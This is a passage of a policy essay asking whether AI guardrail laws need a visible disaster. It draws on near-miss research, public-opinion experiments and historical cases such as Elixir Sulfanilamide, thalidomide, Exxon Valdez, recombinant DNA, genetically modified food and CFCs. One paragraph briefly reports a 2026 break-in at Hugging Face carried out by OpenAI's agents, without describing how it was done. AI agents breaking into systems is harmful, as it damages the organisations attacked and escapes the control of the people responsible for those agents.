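Who received the money explains the study's results better than the voter short-sightedness named in its title. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, while relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Short-sightedness fits the results less well, because voters failed to reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and relief had about the same effect whether the researchers counted one year of it or three.

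A guardrail is an extreme case of a benefit spread across the whole public. Nobody receives a cheque when a company tests its model, and if the test prevents an attack, nobody knows. The nearest AI equivalents of relief are compensation for bereaved families and discounts for people whose power bills have risen. However, one difference is that safety tests cost the Treasury little, because companies pay for most of them. This helps the coalition, because a politician who supports the tests gives up industry donations rather than money that could have gone to voters.

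### When a narrow escape reassures

An AI incident that harms nobody might do little to sustain support for regulation, because research on near misses suggests that people often find them reassuring rather than alarming. In a study published in 2008, the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped a review and ignored a possible design flaw before launching a spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft still worked because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. The manager made the same decisions each time, but people rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

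In another experiment, participants decided for themselves whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe storm was 95% likely. Driving through the storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so the combined chance of disaster was 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms. Both groups saw the same odds, but past luck made the danger feel smaller to the first group.

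A near miss can also have the opposite effect. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and offshore drilling to compare disasters that did not happen with ones that almost happened. People who saw only that past storms had done no damage took more risks. Those given a description that made clear how close the harm had come took more precautions.

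The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 can be read as reassuring or alarming. Nobody died, which suggests that the system can absorb mistakes, but OpenAI's agents could have done the same to a hospital. The argument over whether that summer brought "warning shots", events short of catastrophe that make a larger danger believable, is partly about which reading is fair. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the reassuring one. That is a practical reason for the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings, as the attorneys general have requested, because an investigator can establish how close an incident came to causing serious harm.

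### Showing people the risks of AI

Experiments on attitudes to AI bear more directly on the coalition than evidence from storms and spacecraft. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. But whichever headlines they read, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

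This is good news for a coalition that includes parents and people who fear extinction, because one group's message did not weaken the other's. It also shows that headlines can raise concern without an incident, at least briefly. But outside an experiment, headlines have to compete with other news for attention.

Stories may work on legislators too. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story and others gave expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information. Clicking on a link doesn't mean a legislator will vote for a bill, but all four theories begin with getting attention.

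To learn whether incidents move Republicans and Democrats equally, researchers could randomly assign members of each party to read about a real AI incident, a near miss or something unrelated, and then ask about a specific guardrail. They would need a large sample. If 58% of Republicans support a rule, and 1,000 of them read each version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

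1.96 × √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.3 points.

Comparing the effects on Republicans and Democrats would raise that to about six points. A three-point difference between those effects could matter in Congress, but even this large experiment would probably miss it. The researchers would also have to ask again weeks later, since Downs's theory is about how long concern lasts.

### People want precautions too

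People say they want protection before disaster strikes, which is a serious problem for the argument that support for regulation depends on visible incidents. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) used two large national surveys to challenge the view that voters care only about relief. Large majorities supported more spending on preventing natural and public health disasters, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. They preferred prevention to relief and favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent money on it. Support held up when respondents read arguments for putting relief first, and a majority remained despite partisanship.

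Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so the three political scientists also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. The political scientists also reinterpreted an earlier survey that asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation, while the federal government gave it about 6%, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures.

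The two studies can be reconciled, because Gilens and colleagues told people what candidates had spent, whereas real voters rarely hear about a flood wall that worked. People can want prevention but not reward it because they don't know who provided it. Politicians may then conclude that voters don't care about it. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* urges legislators to see preparedness as a way to win votes. Legislators who want credit for sponsoring AI guardrails would likewise have to tell voters about them.

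Still, Americans have seen floods and pandemics, at least on television, so their support for preventing another one doesn't prove that they will support precautions against something that has never happened. The polls on AI are better evidence that they will, since no AI disaster has occurred.

Kingdon's theory most easily accommodates support that lasts without a disaster. He treated the public mood as part of politics, separate from the problem that an event reveals, so a majority can favour guardrails for years before anything makes them urgent. An election can then open a policy window by changing who holds power. Baumgartner and Jones can also explain action without a disaster, through a shift in attention or a fight in the states. Downs's theory fits less well because in its first stage experts are alarmed but the public is unaware, although he did allow that something other than dramatic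 events could alarm the public. Birkland's theory is about what happens after an event, so it explains little about support that exists without one. But he does explain that such support may not be enough, because opponents of a guardrail can wait instead of having to defeat it.

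## Did earlier technology regulation follow disasters?

Opponents of a guardrail can hold out only until something forces Congress to act, and in the usual account of American regulation, a disaster does so. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call this account the "tragedy narrative": a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with a law. Research comparing many crises finds a less consistent pattern. *Policy Shock* (2017), by Edward Balleisen and his co-authors, examines oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds that some led to new statutes and agencies while others led to small adjustments.

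The idea that regulation follows disasters is easy to believe because people tend to start from a famous law and look back for its cause, and rarely start from a disaster and check whether a law followed. The table lists five events that did lead to new rules. Each time shown runs from the day the danger became widely known to the day the president signed the law or governments adopted the treaty.

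| Event | State of the rules beforehand | Harm | Time | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | bill through the Senate, stuck in the House | about 105 deaths | 8½ months | voice votes |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | bill weakened in a Senate committee | about 17 affected US births, at least 8,000 worldwide | 87 days | 347–0 in the House, unanimous in the Senate |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no major bill | no known deaths, clean-up of about $1 billion | 15 months, for a modest law | part of a routine bill |
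| Chernobyl, 1986 | voluntary international guidelines | about 30 deaths within months, fallout across Europe | 5 months | consensus of governments |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 14 years of deadlock | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | 17 months | 99–0 in the Senate, 360–0 in the House |

The final votes make agreement look easier than it was, as the 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium did.

### A drug bill that was four years old

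In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but no law required it to test the mixture's safety. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that patients in 15 states died that September and October, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and* (1995) puts the toll at 105.

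The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency had no power to seize a medicine for being poisonous. It could act only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, when it contained none.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, five years after Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the first version in June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft that version, recounts some of the history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, and he admitted that his role made him a biased judge. The Senate passed a bill in 1935. The House passed its own in June 1936, by 151 votes to 27, but the bill died a day later in a quarrel over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission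 should police advertising. The Senate tried again in March 1937, seven months before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths became known, and the House did nothing for the rest of the year. Even so, Cavers thought there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass, and the fight was over how strong it would be.

The disaster therefore got the stalled bill passed and led Congress to add a major new requirement. Most of the Act, including its rules on food standards, labels and cosmetics, came from the old bill. The deaths prompted the requirement that a company show a new drug to be safe before selling it. Copeland put this requirement in a separate bill within weeks, and the House later added similar text to the main bill. Cavers conceded that the earlier versions might not have prevented the poisonings, because they mostly let the FDA act after a dangerous product was on sale. He also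 thought that Congress would never have accepted a general licensing system, although after the poisonings it accepted something close to one for new drugs.

There is less evidence of public outrage, the middle step in the tragedy narrative. The New York Times put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers blamed this lack of attention on newspapers and magazines that feared losing advertisements for medicines. The deaths did make the news, so legislators may have acted on the alarm over the elixir even though few voters were following the bill.

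The disaster also did little to weaken organised interests on matters unrelated to the elixir. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as patent medicine makers wanted. In June the House passed a version of the bill that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend an FDA rule nationwide. Apple growers had sought this clause because they disliked the limits on insecticide residue. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, said he would rather keep the old law than have the new one with that clause, and negotiators softened it in the last days. An AI disaster might likewise lead to one strict rule about whatever had gone wrong and leave the disputes over liability and enforcement unresolved.

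*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted the new rule in haste and made human medicines depend on the results of animal tests, although animals often react differently from people. Animal tests would have caught diethylene glycol, which caused the disaster that led to the rule, but the rule may have suited later drugs less well.

### Seventeen births and a leaked story

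Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. His 1961 bill would have weakened drug patents to lower prices, but by the spring of 1962 a Senate subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. Wilbur Cohen, who handled health legislation for President John F. Kennedy, recalls in the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that Kennedy wanted him to work out a compromise with Kefauver. Cohen answered that this would not gain a single vote in the committee "unless something else happens". He eventually negotiated a milder bill with the drug makers' lawyer and a Republican aide, without Kefauver's staff, whom he expected to refuse any compromise.

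Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in more than 40 countries had prescribed, including for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the company seeking approval had not shown it to be safe, as the 1938 Act required. The company had nevertheless given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States. In about seven of these, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

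For Americans, thalidomide was closer to a near miss than a disaster, and like most near misses, it got little attention at first. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen the injured children in Europe, warned Congress that spring, and the press ran a couple of stories. Then Kefauver and his staff leaked an account of Kelsey's role to the Washington Post. The paper put it on the front page on 15 July, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, and newspapers across the country picked it up. Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments 87 days after the Post story. The final House vote was 347 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*.

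The introduction to Cohen's oral history says that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law at all. Time's *Medicine* (1962) also credited the law to national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Saying there would have been no law may go slightly too far, since the drug makers had shown in June that they could accept a weak bill, but the strong bill would not have passed without the scandal.

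Parts of the strong bill responded directly to the thalidomide scandal. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Kefauver added provisions that the agency had drafted to prevent another thalidomide, and the law required companies to get the informed consent of people who took experimental drugs. The law's best-known requirement, that a drug must work, had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. That requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug executive had said that some products did nothing. Congress removed most of the measures on prices, according to *Orphans in the Market*. Kefauver thus used the scandal to pass the effectiveness requirement, but he could not use it to pass the price measures, which he had wanted most and the industry had fought hardest.

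Britain had hundreds of affected children but took much longer to reform than the United States, so the amount of harm did not decide how fast governments acted. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* dates the British reform to the Medicines Act of 1968, which came into effect in 1971. British officials had been discussing the problem quietly before the scandal, but they had no counterpart to the FDA that they could strengthen.

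### Two reactors and a tanker

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

Congress had no major nuclear safety bill waiting and didn't need one, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every commercial reactor and could demand better training and emergency plans under existing law. Congress wrote emergency planning into the commission's budget authorisation in June 1980. Within nine months of the accident, the electricity companies had also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees later called the companies "hostages of each other", because one more accident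 could have closed all their plants.

An agency with licensing powers can respond to a near miss on its own authority. No federal agency licenses AI models, so after a comparable AI event Congress would first have to create that power. AI companies might set up their own inspection body, as the electricity companies did, but AI developers compete for customers in a way that those companies did not.

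The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 led to two binding conventions, which members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted by 26 September. One covered warning other countries about an accident, and the other covered helping them afterwards. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so diplomats had existing text to work from. The conventions were also narrow, dealing with what governments must do after an accident. A binding treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves did not follow until 1994.

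The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the closest parallel to today's argument about AI laws. The tanker ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to pass a general law on who pays for oil spills, and a main obstacle was preemption. The House wanted a federal system to replace the states' liability laws. Senators including George Mitchell of Maine refused to give up the states' right to set stricter rules. A new bill had reached the House eight days before the spill.

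The senators won after the spill. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on new tankers, provided a federal fund for clean-ups, and let states impose heavier liability than the federal law did. Overriding a state's protections is hard to defend while television is showing its beaches covered in oil. It also helped that Mitchell had become Senate majority leader in January 1989, and that three more ships spilled oil in American waters within about a day that June, which kept the subject in the news longer than one accident would have.

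### Harm that changed little

Another mass poisoning, seven years before the elixir, did not change the drug laws. During Prohibition, many poor Americans drank "jake", a ginger extract that was mostly alcohol but legal as a medicine. In 1930 a Boston firm sold batches containing a chemical that damaged the nerves, and thousands of people lost the full use of their legs. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that two partners in the firm received fines and probation, and that an association that claimed 30,000 victims asked for federal compensation and got none. It adds that neighbours, and even some victims, thought the drinkers had brought it on themselves.

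Comparing jake with the elixir is useful because the same agency and the same law covered both. The cases differed in at least two ways. Congress had no drug bill before it in 1930, and few people could blame a child with a sore throat for taking a doctor's prescription. If an AI system helped a criminal hurt people who had been careless with their passwords, the public might view the victims more like the jake drinkers than the children.

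In 2017 hackers stole the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to install a security update released two months before the theft began. Less than seven weeks after Equifax announced the breach on 7 September, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. In May 2018 Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, as one clause of a law that loosened bank regulation, but it passed no general law on data security.

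Data breach bills had been before Congress for more than a decade, but members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The Exxon Valdez spill had helped settle similar disputes over oil. But the theft of Social Security numbers left nothing to film, and few people could show that this particular theft had cost them money. Alabama and South Dakota, the last two states without a law requiring companies to tell people about breaches, both responded by passing one in 2018.

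The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, is more worrying for the AI coalition, because the rail safety bill that followed had so much in its favour. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed after a wheel bearing overheated. Three days later, officials burned off the vinyl chloride in five tank cars, which sent a black cloud over the town. Nobody died, but the accident cost the railway more than $1 billion. Within a month, three Democratic and three Republican senators, led by Ohio's Sherrod Brown and J. D. Vance, had introduced the bill. It called for more heat detectors beside the tracks, two-person crews and larger fines, and Trump endorsed it.

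In May the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 16 to 11, with only two Republicans in favor. The full Senate never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025. The railways lobbied against the bill, and John Thune, who would later work with Klobuchar on AI, objected that it went beyond the causes of the accident and included measures the unions had long wanted. Some opponents preferred to wait for the National Transportation Safety Board, which did not finish its investigation until June 2024. Republicans also had little reason to help Brown pass a bill, because he was up for re-election in a state they hoped to win.

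The rail bill easily met the weak version of the legislator test, with as many Republican sponsors as Democratic ones. It probably failed the strong version, since Democrats and their allies held only 51 Senate seats. The bill needed nine Republican votes to end a filibuster, and then a majority in a Republican House. The draft that Thune wrote with Klobuchar has a party leader behind it, which the rail bill lacked. But sponsors from both parties, a visible accident and Trump's support were not enough to pass the rail bill in 2023.

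### COVID-19 and the speed of the split

The COVID-19 pandemic killed far more people than all these events together, and it divided the parties almost at once. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. A Pew survey from 10 to 16 March found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the health of the American population. By July, concern had risen to 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans, and the gap had grown from 26 points to 39.

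Behaviour split along party lines just as fast. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between 20 and 23 March. Republicans were already less likely than Democrats to report following the official health advice, and party predicted people's behaviour and policy views more consistently than anything else the survey measured. Politicians had given people different cues. Jon Green and colleagues (2020) found that, in tweets up to the end of March, Democrats in Congress stressed the danger to health and to workers, while Republicans stressed China and business.

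The parties did agree about money, though not about rules. On 25 March 2020 the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief, and it suggests that relief might be the first thing Congress agrees on after an AI disaster. But a disaster can also leave a government with less authority to prevent the next one. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited the powers of public health officials, according to a count by Kaiser Health News.

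Chatham House, a London research institute that has studied how an AI crisis might affect international rules, treats the pandemic as the type of crisis to avoid. People disputed where the virus came from, experts became political figures, and governments blamed one another. Chatham House focuses on relations between countries, but all three problems also occurred between Republicans and Democrats.

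### What separates the two groups

Four conditions might explain why some of these events led to law: a clear cause, an existing agency, a ready proposal, and no party already committed to opposing it. The table applies these conditions to the American cases that needed a new statute.

| Event | Clear cause | Existing agency | Ready proposal | No party against it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
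| *Law followed* | | | | |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | yes | yes | yes, except for the safety rule | yes |
| Thalidomide | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exxon Valdez | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Little or no new protection* | | | | |
| Jake | yes | yes, but weak | no | yes |
| Equifax | yes | yes, with limited powers | yes, several rivals | no |
| East Palestine | yes | yes | yes, within a month | no |
| COVID-19 | disputed | yes | no | yes |

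The table can only suggest which conditions matter, because it has just seven cases, chosen by people who already knew how they had ended. A clear cause and an existing agency seem to help, but they are not enough, since East Palestine and Equifax had both. The last column separates the groups better. The drug bill of the 1930s had many opponents, but they did not all belong to one party. When the Senate voted 44 to 29 in 1935 to limit the FDA's power to seize mislabelled products, Cavers noted that senators ignored party lines. Republicans in 2023, by contrast, had an established dislike of new mandates on business and of union demands.

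COVID-19 is the exception in that column. Neither party had a position on masks or closures before 2020, and both had one within weeks. So an issue on which the parties have no position stays nonpartisan only as long as their leaders see no advantage in taking sides, and a president who has to answer for a disaster has an immediate reason to take one.

Chatham House drew a similar list from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It emphasises an agreed description of the problem, someone with recognised authority to act, existing institutions to act through, and aligned incentives. It also thinks the prospects for action are best when harm strikes all the major powers equally, in a field where people trust the experts.

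Trust in experts is worth adding to the four conditions, because distrust of them caused much of the damage in 2020. Equal harm seems less important. Only Alaska suffered from the Exxon Valdez spill, but senators from every state voted for the law. The United States joined both Chernobyl conventions although hardly any of the fallout landed there. Harm that crosses a border may be enough to produce a treaty. Three Mile Island contaminated no other country and produced no treaty, while Chernobyl produced two in five months. But cross-border harm doesn't guarantee a quick or universal agreement. COVID-19 harmed the whole world, and countries adopted a pandemic agreement only in 2025, without the United States.

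WannaCry was a limited cyber incident, though it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in one day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks and put a new, respected cyber security centre in charge, but hardly any international rules followed because no institution had the authority to make them. An AI system that disrupted hospitals without killing many people might likewise lead to changes inside existing agencies but little action from Congress.

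The financial crisis counts as a success on Chatham House's terms because large reforms followed. The main US reform, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39 with three Republicans in favour, and Congress loosened parts of it in 2018. So a disaster can lead to a major law without creating a bipartisan coalition, if one party has the votes. Such a law passes the law test for a while, but the other party has no stake in keeping it.

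Of the four conditions, AI already meets the one for proposals, with bills in Congress and state laws that could serve as models. Its weak points are the cause and the agency. After an AI disaster, the developer and the user could blame each other, and both could blame whoever had left a system open to attack, while most of the records would be on a company's servers. Balleisen and his co-authors discuss permanent safety boards and special commissions as ways to find out what went wrong. Their investigations need time as well as access to records. The commission on Three Mile Island reported in seven months, but the safety board took 16 months to report on East Palestine, and by then the rail bill had been stalled for a year.

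The fourth condition could change before any disaster happens. Senior Republicans have endorsed some guardrails, so the party is not yet committed against them. But if a serious AI disaster occurred before January 2029, the president would be someone who has called the dangers a hoax. He could change his mind, or he could blame China, a careless company or the Democrats in Congress. If he blamed others, Republican legislators would have to choose between accepting his explanation and supporting the bill.

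## Has any technology been regulated before it did serious harm?

Governments have sometimes regulated a technology before it did serious harm. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone, although nobody could identify a person the damage had hurt. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s without evidence that the crops had made anyone ill. But in the 1970s, Congress considered a dozen bills on genetic engineering and passed none. American voters once agreed about global warming, but they have since split so widely that federal climate policy now changes with the president.

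### Scientists who changed their minds

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Many of them worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and cause an epidemic, though no one had fallen ill. As Johnson recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy's panel then asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended stricter precautions for the experiments they thought riskier.

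The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes four levels of laboratory, the highest with airlocks and protective clothing. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their NIH money. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the work they funded. The rules were voluntary for anyone without federal funding, but most companies chose to follow them.

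Politicians of both parties wanted to go further. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a commission in 1975 to study such breakthroughs, and *Germ Line Gene Editing* names two Republican cosponsors, Richard Schweiker and Jacob Javits. The next year Kennedy and Javits urged President Gerald Ford to extend the NIH rules to all public and private research. Some cities acted on their own. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT paused their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied them. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

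Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium. Kennedy's bill and a House bill got through committee, but neither chamber voted on them. One obstacle was disagreement over preemption. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the House bill gave federal standards strong power to override local ones, while Kennedy defended the right of cities and states to set stricter rules.

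The other obstacle was that the scientists had changed their minds. By April 1977, several originators of the guidelines thought they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, the annual gathering where the alarm had begun, wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, regretted that the biologists had not sooner consulted experts on infection, who thought *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that legislators' enthusiasm "cooled progressively during 1977-78". He was not neutral, since he preferred guidelines to a statute, but Johnson's chronology of the bills matches his.

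The NIH relaxed its rules as time passed without an accident. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments. A year later the agency loosened the precautions for much of the work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Two scientists proposed making all the rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed binding on institutions with NIH funding. Over three decades, the experiments did not accidentally produce a new epidemic germ.

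Opponents of AI guardrails predict this same outcome, in which experts take fright, a few years pass without harm, and the experts are embarrassed. It was also reasonable for the coalition to break up, because the people who had raised the alarm had better evidence by then. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect. K-12 changed little between 1975 and 1981, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next one. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

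### Mad cows and modified soya

In 1990 the European Community required companies to get approval before releasing genetically modified organisms, years before anyone sold food made from them in Europe. Few shoppers seemed to mind such food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

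On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) had probably spread to people. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. The human form of the disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. That autumn, the first shipments of American soya to include genetically modified beans arrived, with the modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Environmental groups that had campaigned against genetic engineering since the 1980s could now point out that the officials who said the soya was safe had said the same about beef.

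BSE spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. But the disease ruined trust in the people who judged whether food was safe. From October 1998 European governments approved no new genetically modified crops, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block approvals until the rules were stricter. New laws in 2001 and 2003 required monitoring, records that trace each ingredient, and a label on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was modified. Approvals resumed in May 2004.

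The contrast with the United States supports the view that BSE mattered. Americans ate the same crops with little protest, and their country had no known case of BSE until December 2003. But the 1990 law came before the crisis, so BSE can explain only why the rules became so strict. European farmers also had a commercial reason to keep American imports out, and the modified soya helped growers without giving shoppers better taste or lower prices.

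Support for the European rules lasted for decades after the crisis, even though nobody has confirmed an illness caused by an approved modified food. In 2015 the European Union let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. Most Europeans noticed no downside to refusing these foods, and each new crop needed a fresh decision, so opponents had regular chances to object. EU negotiators did not agree to free many gene-edited plants from most of the rules until December 2025.

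In the United States, the main fight over genetically modified food was about labels, and it ended with Congress preempting state law. Vermont's labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016, and that month Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule that let companies put the information behind a code for shoppers to scan. The Senate vote was 63 to 30. In 2025, a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them got only one vote in the Senate, but the Vermont case suggests that preemption can get 60 votes there if it includes a mild federal substitute.

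Social media may have made Americans more likely to distrust AI, much as mad cow disease made Europeans more likely to distrust genetically modified food. Parents who believe that technology companies hid social media's harm to their children are unlikely to trust what those companies say about chatbots. If so, some of the support for AI guardrails comes from experience with social media and doesn't depend on an AI disaster.

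### Spray cans and a hole over Antarctica

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

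Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom survives its reaction with ozone and can react again, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

American governments acted on the hypothesis alone. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. Two years later Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most CFC sprays. Sprays were easy to ban because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants could replace them, and many customers had already switched. The CFCs in refrigerators and foam had no ready substitute, and the EPA's 1980 plan to limit all CFC production was never adopted.

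Then the danger seemed to shrink, as it had for recombinant DNA. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes, and Ronald Reagan's first head of the EPA showed little interest in the subject.

Three things kept the issue going in those years. The 1977 law gave an environmental group grounds to sue the EPA in 1984 for failing to act. The United Nations Environment Programme kept diplomats talking, and in March 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna that set up a way to negotiate cuts but did not require any. British scientists in Antarctica continued the ozone measurements they had begun in the 1950s, and in May 1985 they reported that the amount overhead each October had fallen by more than a third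 since the early 1970s.

The hole alarmed the public, but when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers were still flying instruments through the hole to find out whether CFCs had caused it. The protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and set regular reviews so that they could tighten the limits later. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-destroying substances, compared with 1990.

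In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The prospect of rules therefore helped to create the substitutes, and expecting them weakened resistance to the rules. Many accounts get this order partly wrong when they say that the treaty was possible because industry had substitutes. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to another American law, which would not have bound its European competitors.

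Reagan's officials disagreed about the treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses. Secretary of State George Shultz and the new EPA head, Lee Thomas, wanted a strong treaty, and the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefit of avoiding skin cancers far exceeded the cost. Reagan, who had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, backed a strong treaty. His support gave Republicans a cue to favour regulation from a president who usually opposed it. The Senate had already urged a strong agreement by 80 votes to 2, and it approved the protocol 83 to 0.

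### From one point to forty

Global warming became a political issue in the hot summer of 1988, and at first Republicans did not treat it as a Democratic cause. During that year's campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

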